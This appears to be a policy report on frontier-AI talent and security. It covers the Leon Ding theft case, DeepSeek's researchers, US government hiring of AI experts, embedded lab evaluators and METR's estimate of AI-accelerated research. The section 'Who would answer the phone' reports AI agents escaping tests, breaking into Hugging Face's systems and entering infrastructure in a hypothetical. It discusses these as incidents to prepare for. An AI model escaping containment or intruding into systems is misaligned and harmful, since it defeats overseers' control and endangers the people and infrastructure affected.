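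Ding, a Chinese citizen also known as Leon Ding, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer for the data centers where it trains AI models. In May 2022, around the time a Chinese startup was recruiting him as its chief technology officer, he began copying internal documents. He pasted their contents into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. This got around Google's monitoring system.

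The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential* says the engineer stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential information. Prosecutors later counted 1,255 documents and estimated 14,000 pages, which probably includes everything he transferred. They based their case on 105 documents describing Google's custom AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department's list includes no model weights or methods for training a model.

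Google took about a year and a half to notice. By 2023 Ding was running his own Chinese startup, Zhisuan, and telling investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputers. He also asked a former intern to scan his badge at Google's headquarters while Ding was in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Google found out about the startup after he gave a public talk at a Chinese technology conference, and cut off his network access that December.

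So Ding drew attention to himself because he needed to advertise. A thief who quietly passed the same files to an established company might have escaped notice for much longer.

### Theft without espionage

In January 2026 a jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage (Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026)). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an organization it controls. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled earlier in the case that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft.

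Prosecutors had some evidence of a link to the Chinese state. In late 2023 Ding applied to a Shanghai "talent plan", a government program that recruits experts, and promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards. He also hoped to work with two state-controlled organizations on a supercomputer and custom chips. But he had finished copying the documents by spring 2023, and his plans to work with the state dated from that September or later.

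On August 20, Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found that by late 2023 Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026), and he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

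Ding faced up to ten years in prison on each theft count. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the acquittals, and Ding is appealing his convictions.

In October, before the appeals were decided, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus, a program that had given the startup seed money, and on three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry responded that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

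The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. This distinction matters a great deal for a criminal charge but less for national security, because a private company can later sell a design to the state or be forced to hand it over. Prosecutors who want a reliable conviction can charge theft alone, which requires no foreign link. But less than a year in prison may not deter someone who expects a large signing bonus or a startup of his own.

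### What the files could not teach

Ding's lawyer compared each document to one piece of a complex puzzle. She argued that Google's technology was valuable because the company had spent billions of dollars building it, and that knowing what Google did was not worth much by itself. A prosecutor told the jury that Ding stole because he wanted more from his career "than his own knowledge or skill could provide".

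Both were partly right. Good documents can save an engineer years of work, especially if they record designs that already run at full scale. But a chip design is little use without a factory that can make the chip, and American export controls keep the most advanced factories from making powerful AI chips for Chinese companies. The software for coordinating chips may have been more useful in China, where companies make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together.

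A reader of the files would also have lacked much of what Google's engineers learned while building the machines, such as which earlier designs failed and why. Soviet physicists had the same problem with the bomb design they got from Klaus Fuchs. Ding could have filled some of the gaps, since he had worked on these systems for four years. But one software engineer could hardly have replaced the specialists in chips, networks and cooling, and prosecutors said he had lied to investors about his credentials.

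Ding's case does not show how much the files were worth, because nobody seems to have built anything with them. He argued that he never disclosed the secrets.

### Where a secret ends and a skill begins

US law protects information as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because it is secret. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents failed this test because Google had described much of the technology in public patents and had even marked a cartoon "Confidential". The jury still convicted him on all seven categories of secrets.

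An employee's general skill, however, belongs to the employee. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Google may use what experience has taught her about choosing experiments and spotting a training run that is about to fail. She may not take OpenAI's code or use its secret formula for mixing training data, even if she only memorized the formula.

Much frontier AI expertise falls between those examples. Suppose she remembers that a promising method failed in a very large training run and advises her new colleagues not to try it. She is using her experience, but also an unpublished result that cost her old employer millions of dollars. A court would find it hard to separate the two, and OpenAI would probably never learn of the conversation.

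Companies in many other states reduce this risk with non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a rival for a set period, such as a year. California has refused to enforce nearly all of them since 1872. Its courts also reject the argument that someone who takes a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets, so a company there generally has to show that a former employee has misused a secret or is threatening to.

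The line also protects American companies from each other. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving in 2016, and joined Uber later that year. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, longer than Ding's term, but President Trump pardoned him before he served it.

California's rule makes no exception when the new employer is in Beijing. Export controls fill part of that gap, because telling a foreign company about controlled technology can be an illegal export even if nothing is written down. Since 2022, American citizens and green card holders have also needed a license to help Chinese factories make advanced chips. No equally broad rule covers helping a Chinese lab train a model. Congress could create one for the few people who have led frontier training runs, but it would be hard to apply to Chinese citizens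 who go home and use what they remember.

### Feith's advice to Congress

David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the House Intelligence Committee in 2026 that American counterintelligence has to extend to private companies that hold sensitive technology. His *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* lists three threats to frontier labs: hacking, employees who betray them, and "distillation", or training a model on a stronger model's answers.

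He wanted Congress to treat the Ding case as a warning and to ask what Google and the government had changed since. He proposed a lasting security agreement between the government and the labs. The government would share classified threat intelligence and help with investigations and vetting. In return, the labs would meet serious standards for monitoring, responding to break-ins, and controlling access to sensitive systems.

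Feith's list of what to watch includes conduct such as undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity. Ding fit this description well, since he had a second employer, a company of his own and a false badge record. A system that looked for such conduct might have caught him in 2022 or 2023, without any rule about Chinese citizens.

His less familiar point is that a startup can become important to national security within months, and Washington has no systematic way of noticing. He suggests offering such companies a named counterintelligence contact, security assessments and help with suspicious approaches, with stricter obligations only for those that receive classified information or sensitive contracts. This would suit a company like Thinking Machines Lab in its first months, because a team of 30 may know as much as a department at a frontier lab but have hardly any security staff.

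The Soviet Union still needed years to build a bomb after Klaus Fuchs handed over the design. Feith therefore overstates what spies can achieve when he says that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only until Soviet espionage penetrated the Manhattan Project.

Monitoring files also doesn't protect conversations. In October 2026 a former OpenAI product engineer stood accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court kept him in custody after prosecutors argued that he had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. The accusation remains unproved, but if it is true, the device could have recorded ideas short enough to give away in conversation, and a security program aimed only at China might have overlooked him.

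### Who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek surprised many Americans in January 2025, when its R1 model came close to the best American reasoning models. In *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the 223 people who wrote five of the company's technical papers. They found that more than half had never left China to study or work.

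Zegart and Johnston found in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that about a quarter of the DeepSeek researchers had worked or studied in the United States, and that 63 percent of that group spent only one year there. A year at an American university can teach someone a lot about research, but it gives little access to what OpenAI or Google keeps secret.

A quarter of the DeepSeek authors in the study had American ties. That is hard to reconcile with what the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024, that nobody who worked on its V2 model had come back from overseas. At least some of the 31 people whom Zegart and Johnston call the key team were also established researchers, rather than the brilliant beginners others credited for the company's success, since the group averaged more than 1,500 citations each.

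*DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026), a June 2026 update, covers DeepSeek's later work. It reports that 70.3 percent of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China. The 80 contributors with some American affiliation averaged 4,108 citations, more than any other group in the sample, and most of them now work in China. Most of the 13 people who had spent at least five years in the United States also went back to China.

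The 70 percent return rate does not measure how likely a Chinese researcher in the United States is to leave, because Johnston and Zegart studied people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. Someone who settled in California would rarely appear in that group, so a high share of returnees was almost guaranteed. Sheehan and Zhuang instead started with researchers in the United States, looked for those who left, and found that most established Chinese researchers stayed.

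The sample has other limits. Author lists may include interns and university partners who did little of the work, and they do not show who made the main decisions. Thirteen people are too few to support the update's finding that time spent in America did not predict who stayed. A few famous researchers can greatly raise an average citation count, and DeepSeek's papers are now very widely cited. DeepSeek may also be unusual among Chinese labs, since Moonshot AI's founder, for instance, has an American doctorate.

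The share of researchers who never left China is the most useful result and the one least affected by these problems. The affiliation records may have missed some short stays abroad, but probably not enough to change the result much. DeepSeek could hire most of its staff from within China, where about two-fifths of the leading conference's researchers now work.

If every author with American ties had stayed in the United States, DeepSeek would have lost about a quarter of its contributors, including some of the best known. That would have hurt the company, perhaps badly if they taught the others, but it probably would not have stopped it. DeepSeek would still have had most of its contributors and a large supply of graduates to recruit from.

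### Recruiting abroad and restricting travel at home

China's government still works hard to bring experts back. Its best-known recruitment program, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and offered overseas scientists money, laboratories and senior posts. Officials stopped publicizing it around 2018, when American investigators began looking into its members. Joining such a program is not in itself a crime in the United States, but hiding membership from an employer or funding agency can be.

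Shi, Liu and Wang studied the plan's branch for younger scientists in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?* (2023). The recruits were very good, but the very best scientists tended to stay abroad. After returning to China, the recruits published more than similar scientists who had stayed overseas, mainly because China gave them more money and larger teams. The recruits were academics in many fields, so the result may not apply to frontier labs, but it suggests that the resources a country gives its recruits can matter as much as whom it recruits.

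Beijing also tries to keep AI experts from leaving. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal secrets, or that American authorities might detain them to use in negotiations. Soon afterward The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because the company's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding their passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two co-founders of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, from leaving while regulators examined its sale to Meta.

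These reports suggest that Chinese officials think losing some individuals would do harm, which is a fairly weak sign of key-person dependence. Many Chinese state employees, including schoolteachers, have to hand in their passports, so the government limits travel even for people it can replace. Officials may also restrict a researcher to protect secrets, even if colleagues could easily do the same job. In the Manus case, they were probably trying to control the sale of a company more than to protect rare skill.

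China's travel limits may also make it harder to recruit researchers from abroad. A Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of going home has to consider whether China would let her leave again. If she stays because of that risk, the United States benefits, as long as it does not treat her as a suspect.

### Recipes without kitchens

An important objection to this focus on people is that Chinese labs mainly lack chips. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, made this argument on a podcast from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen," he said. He said China has tremendous talent and abundant energy, and that computing power is the one thing it lacks. The heads of China's top labs say much the same.

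Feith's testimony includes an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, may produce 1 to 2 percent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Chinese labs also buy, smuggle or remotely rent foreign chips, but they still have much less computing capacity than their American rivals.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a theft can help under those conditions. Treat a lab's effective computing power as its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If an American lab has ten times the chips of a Chinese lab and methods twice as efficient, it is ahead by a factor of 20. If the Chinese lab then steals every method, the gap falls to a factor of ten and stays there until the Chinese lab gets more chips or finds better ideas of its own. Stolen methods are therefore valuable but may not be enough to close the gap.

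Skill still matters when chips are scarce. A lab with few chips has to choose its experiments more carefully, and DeepSeek became famous partly for getting good results from limited hardware. Moonshot has likewise kept up with Meta, almost certainly with far fewer chips. Chip supply probably limits how far Chinese labs can go in a given year, and the quality of their researchers determines how close they get to that limit.

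Distillation makes capability depend even less on experts, because a lab can learn from a rival's model without hiring or bribing anyone. Chhabra estimated that American labs were six to nine months ahead in mid-2026 and would have been closer to 18 months ahead without distillation. His OpenAI counterpart, Sasha Baker, put the lead at about six months and thought China would have very capable models anyway. Both work for companies that compete with Chinese labs and want the government to act against distillation, so the 18-month estimate may well be too high.

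### Guarding secrets and competing with graduates

If Chhabra is right, stopping distillation would add roughly nine to twelve months to the American lead. That would help because even a few months can give defenders time to fix software flaws before a rival's model can exploit them. Better monitoring inside American labs could also extend the lead, although nobody has a good estimate of how much Chinese labs have gained from insiders.

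None of these measures would take away what DeepSeek's staff learned in Beijing or Hangzhou. Catching everyone like Ding would not have affected most of the company's authors. According to Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, Hoover and Stanford researchers concluded that visa curbs and export controls alone can no longer close the talent gap. Zegart and Johnston want the United States to improve science education and compete harder for researchers from around the world.

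Improving the school system is sound advice, but it would produce few AI researchers within ten years. Keeping people already in the country works faster. A graduate who stays certainly adds to American capability, but China's loss depends on how easily it can replace her, and it often can because it has so many graduates. The main reason to keep her is therefore the work she would do in the United States.

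Security rules based on nationality would work against this goal. Checks for a hidden second job or unexplained copying would put off far fewer people and would have been more likely to catch Ding.

Chip controls are the main tool that works against both thieves and well-trained rivals, since both need chips to run their models. The controls become less effective as China's own chip factories improve, and they give Chinese researchers a strong reason to find more efficient methods. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so American labs can use them too, usually with far more chips.

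## How government tries to obtain the AI expertise it lacks

Vetting lab employees, writing export rules and checking a company's safety claims all take people who understand frontier models, and the US government employs few of them. Two reports from November 2025 describe the shortage. One of them, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, written by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, found the expertise concentrated in a handful of companies. Private owners hold almost 94 percent of the computing power in the United States, so an expert who joins the government can use much less of it.

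The Institute for Law & AI interviewed people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits for *Building AI Surge Capacity*. It concluded that most of the people who could handle an AI emergency work outside government. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, and others work at universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers such as RAND. The government's own teams, such as those at the national laboratories, are small and overextended.

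In a crisis, the government would need these people within days or weeks. The institute's scenarios include a hostile group using a model to design a biological weapon, a backdoor in software that runs critical infrastructure, and an AI agent that spreads across networks. The skills needed range from testing models to tracing corrupted data, and few people have more than one or two of them.

The institute wants the government to borrow experts in an emergency, partly because employing hundreds of them permanently at private-sector pay would be "prohibitively expensive". That seems exaggerated. Three hundred people at $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, about 0.03 percent of a Pentagon budget of roughly $1 trillion. Legal limits on federal pay are a bigger obstacle than the money. The institute also argues, more convincingly, that AI changes so fast that experts who leave the frontier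 soon fall behind.

### A center with $10 million

Egan and colleagues wanted the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests new models, to become the government's main source of technical expertise and its lead agency on AI risks. A year later, the center has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and little has gone well.

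The US center for AI safety has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Anthropic spends an average of $107,000 a month on each employee, so $10 million would cover about eight of its employees for a year. If a federal specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, which is a guess, the center's entire budget would pay for 40 specialists.

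In April 2026 the government hired a director for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of the center's parent agency has been filling in since. The center has stopped publishing its test results. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

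Intelligence officials have taken on more of the work. DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) has a key role in the government's voluntary testing program and wants access to "all" models (*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In October the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took charge of a White House task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

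The NSA has many more technical staff than CAISI, and they already have security clearances, so it is a sensible place to test whether a model can break into computer networks. But secrecy makes its findings harder for outside researchers to check. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter the center's findings, while others think the connection could bring it more money.

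### Hiring authorities and Tech Force

Agencies can already bypass ordinary federal hiring in several ways. The Institute for Law & AI considers three of them the most promising for a crisis.

| Authority | Advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency and the home employer can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies, including frontier labs |
| Expert and consultant appointments | Open to private-sector staff | Appointees may not do work that regular employees already do |
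| Schedule A appointments | Cover a wider range of work | No way to share the cost with the home employer |

All three routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several months more, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take over a year. Only U.S. citizens can get these clearances, which rules out many researchers at American labs. Past drug use may exclude others.

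Owning stock is another barrier. A federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances or their employer's, unless they get a waiver. An OpenAI researcher might therefore have to sell her shares before a two-month stint advising the government on AI, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper from the America First Policy Institute, also lists divestment rules as a barrier, along with pay caps and slow hiring, and proposes that Congress create a special authority for "Highly Qualified AI Experts".

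The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, tells agencies to use their special hiring and pay authorities, but it can't raise pay limits set by Congress. The ordinary ceiling on a federal salary is a little under $200,000, less than Anthropic spends on an average employee in two months. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* proposes exempting national security AI jobs from the ceiling, as Congress has done for some cybersecurity jobs. The advocacy group is probably right that this would help recruiting, but even a $400,000 salary would not attract many people from a frontier lab unless they already wanted to serve.

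Tech Force, the largest hiring effort so far, places early-career engineers in agencies for two years. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, launched it in December 2025. About 10 engineers had started by May 2026 and 60 by June. By November 17 the number was about 500, half the goal for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). An Energy Department official complained that bringing in new hires still took too long.

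President Biden's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. The Pentagon now has its own recruiting program, War Force, which plans to recruit hundreds of engineers with AI and data skills (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). The government also needs younger staff, since only 7 percent of its workers are under 30 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

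A Tech Force recruit two years out of college has rarely made decisions about a frontier training run, but can know how to install a model, test it on an agency's own work and notice when a contractor is making false claims. For most agencies, such recruits may be more useful than a famous researcher. The program barely competes with the labs for the few hundred people who have frontier training experience.

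The program creates conflicts of interest. OpenAI and Meta are among its partner companies. Partners nominate employees for temporary government service and help engineers find private jobs afterward, according to OPM. An engineer might therefore help choose between two AI suppliers while hoping to work for one of them. The conflict-of-interest law doesn't apply to a hoped-for job until the official starts negotiating for it. Agencies should keep these engineers out of decisions about the company that nominated them, and preferably out of all large AI purchases.

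### The Strategic Reserve

NSPM-11 also directed OPM to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve by October 3, 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* describes its members as "top non-governmental experts", who would help the government when it needed them.

The order is so loosely worded that a few planning meetings would satisfy it. By early December there was no public sign that the reserve had members, a budget or a director, although OPM may have started preparing it privately. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that Congress has neither funded the reserve nor established it in law, so a later president could drop it.

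The Institute for Law & AI had already proposed a more detailed version. The government would vet and clear members in advance, and they would train together regularly. Like military reservists, they would have pay and job protection while they served. They would work as special government employees, a legal category for people who serve no more than 130 days in a year.

This would largely solve the problem of clearance delays, at least for citizens. The harder problem is that the people best qualified to join already work at frontier labs. A hospital and the military reserve can both count on the same nurse, but only one of them will have her in an emergency. Similarly, a lab whose model has just caused a disaster will want all its experts working there, and so will its competitors if they use similar methods.

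The reserve would therefore add most if it recruited people the labs do not already have, such as university researchers, recent retirees and staff at the national laboratories. They would know less about the newest models, but the government could narrow that gap by paying for them to spend a few weeks each year testing unreleased models.

### Detachment 201

The Army tried a smaller version of this idea in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve and put them in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI who was advising Thinking Machines Lab.

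The Army expected each of the unit's four members to serve about 120 hours a year, for a total of 480 hours, or about a quarter of one full-time job. They can give advice and make introductions in that time but can't do much technical work. Only McGrew had led research on frontier models, so the unit mainly gave the Army access to executives with formal authority and useful contacts.

All four came from companies that sell to the military or might want to, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. The Army said they would not work on matters involving their employers. Less than two months later, it signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Palantir had been a major Army supplier for years, and there is no evidence that Sankar influenced the deal. But an executive can help his company without working on its contracts, for example by persuading generals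 that they need the kind of software it makes.

Still, the government can order reserve officers to active duty in an emergency, which it can't do with consultants, and the officers can't simply resign if they dislike the mission. That might matter if researchers refused to help, although few of those most likely to refuse would accept a commission.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Private evaluators have recently gained better access to unreleased models than most officials have. Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The company compared the six to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

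In mid-November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed set of questions and publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR has already shown some independence. In November it publicly criticized Anthropic's August risk report for understating how much the company's research was speeding up. But readers have to trust METR's account of most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted the details that could have helped others speed up their own research.

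Comparing METR to bank examiners overstates its independence. Bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right to see a bank's books, while METR has access because Anthropic granted it. An evaluator that expects to need the same access next year has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody asks it to be.

Few people can do this work, and many of them know each other. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and METR now has people inside two competing labs. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so one of OpenAI's assessors is partly owned by a competitor. These ties don't make the assessors' findings wrong, but they make them less useful as a second opinion.

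Private evaluators could start work quickly because they didn't need government clearances to see the labs' own models. Without clearances, however, they may be unable to see intelligence about how foreign spies are attacking those models. Congress could make the arrangement much more useful to the government by requiring labs to give the unredacted reports to a designated agency. That agency would need enough skilled staff to understand them, and CAISI would struggle to meet that need on its present budget.

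### Who would answer the phone

Suppose a frontier lab discovers that agents running on one of its unreleased models have escaped a test and entered the control systems of several power companies. OpenAI's agents did something similar, though much less dangerous, when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

The government would first call people who work for the lab. Perhaps 20 of them know the model well enough to predict what it will do next, and only the lab can quickly shut off the copies on its own servers. The power companies' engineers would know which equipment is safe to disconnect. The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could trace the intrusion. Clayton might coordinate the response as head of the White House task force, but it would be much better to decide who coordinates before the Friday night.

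Officials would also want a second opinion, because the lab has reasons to play down the danger. It may face lawsuits, and bad news could hurt a planned stock sale. Suppose the Strategic Reserve exists by then and has 100 members: 30 from this lab, 40 from its competitors, and 30 from universities and nonprofits.

The 30 from the lab could not normally advise the government on what to do about their own employer unless an official waived the conflict-of-interest rule, though they could still help as company employees. The 40 from other labs understand similar models, but the same rule might exclude them because their employers would gain if the government shut this one down. The lab would also be very reluctant to show them its code. That leaves 30 people, or 20 if a third of them lack a current clearance or can't come.

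Those 20 would be working with a model they had never seen. An evaluator already working inside the lab would be much more useful that weekend, but her access agreement might forbid her to tell the government what she knows. Labs and agencies should agree now that evaluators may speak to a named official in an emergency. The government should also draft conflict-of-interest waivers in advance for narrow tasks, such as explaining how a model works.

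Lab employees should supply the facts and shut down the model copies they control, while people with no stake in the company check what the employees say. Officials should decide what to order the company to do. An order can make a company switch off a model, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't make a frightened engineer explain the problem clearly. Regular exercises would help, because people cooperate more easily with someone they have met. Egan and colleagues recommend holding these exercises with companies and nonprofits.

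*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that after AI models escaped last summer, the White House worked out safety measures with the companies in secret, and lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc". The White House had to work with the companies because they had the models and the experts. Some secrecy was reasonable while the weaknesses remained unfixed. But without independent experts, officials had few ways to tell whether the companies were proposing the best measures or only the cheapest.

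### From the White House to OpenAI

People with government experience also move to the labs. Dean Ball joined the White House science office in April 2025 and was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He left that August, worked as a writer and think-tank fellow, and later joined OpenAI.

When Ball left, the government lost a policy expert who understood both the technology and how Washington makes decisions, and OpenAI gained him. The government lost no skill in training models, because he does not build them. His months of independent work before joining OpenAI make it less likely that he shaped policy to please a future employer. However, officials who expect to work in the industry may still avoid annoying it, even if they have no particular employer in mind.

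Federal law restricts what former officials can do on specific matters they handled, such as a contract with a particular company, but it has much less effect on those who worked on broad policy. Congress could impose a longer waiting period, but the Institute for Law & AI already lists restrictions after government service among the reasons experts hesitate to serve. A two-year ban might be fair for someone who held a senior post for years, but it would be absurd for a researcher who helps during a three-week emergency.

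### Widening the pool

Except for Tech Force, these programs mostly borrow people the labs have already trained. Public research funding could instead increase the number of experts. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation announced an operations center for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power they could not otherwise afford. The University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run the center, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026).

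In July the government also pledged $5 billion to bring more AI into the scientific research it supports. But Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. Using AI to study proteins does not teach anyone to train a frontier model, and cuts elsewhere could reduce the number of doctoral students who might have learned to train one.

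A more direct approach would be to pay university and national laboratory teams to train large models and publish how they did it, including what went wrong. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to such a project at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle.

A government can afford such training runs far more easily than a university can. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3. At $2 per chip-hour, repeating that run would cost about $60 million, or a little over 1 percent of the $5 billion pledge. Salaries, failed attempts and data preparation would add a good deal to that. A team would still learn how to choose experiments and how to fix a large run when it goes wrong.

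Open research would also help China. The risk is fairly small if the projects stay a generation behind the frontier, because Chinese labs already publish detailed methods at that level. Teams should not publish ways to make models better at hacking or designing weapons, and they may need to keep some test results private.

Many of the graduates would leave for Anthropic or OpenAI as soon as they finished, and the government could not match the pay. Scholarships that require a few years of public service, which already exist in cybersecurity, would keep some of them for a while. Even those who left would make the labs less dependent on the people they have now. Those who stayed in government could tell officials whether a lab's explanation of a failed test was plausible, and they would have no job at the lab to protect.

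## Whether AI that does AI research makes a few people matter less

Public training programs take years to produce experts, and by then AI may do much of the work they trained for. Frontier labs already use their models to write code, set up experiments and propose training methods. If the models take over the best researchers' work, the country may depend less on those researchers and more on whoever controls the models.

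### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

The best public evidence comes from METR, whose evaluators had unusually wide access to Anthropic. A team equal to about two and a half full-time employees worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free. The evaluators saw figures on training compute and staffing, as well as test scores for unreleased models, but did not try those models.

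In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

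The public part of the calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025 and got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only errors in the models' scores. Other assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included other companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to such tests less than its competitors do.

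METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guessed AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

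Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but readers can't see why, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

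In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The public evidence makes a substantial speedup likely, but it is too weak to establish a factor of two.

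### A faster lab may still need the same people

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a gain that large could merely double the company's progress. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

Progress comes from more compute and from better methods. Suppose each supplied half of the earlier progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. To double total progress, methods then have to improve three times as fast:

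(2 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 3.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the experiments get no extra compute, tripling the pace takes nine times (three squared) as much labor. Cotra considers a range of four to nine, then settles on roughly ten times as much labor to allow for good ideas getting harder to find.

That is close to the staff's estimate, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably.

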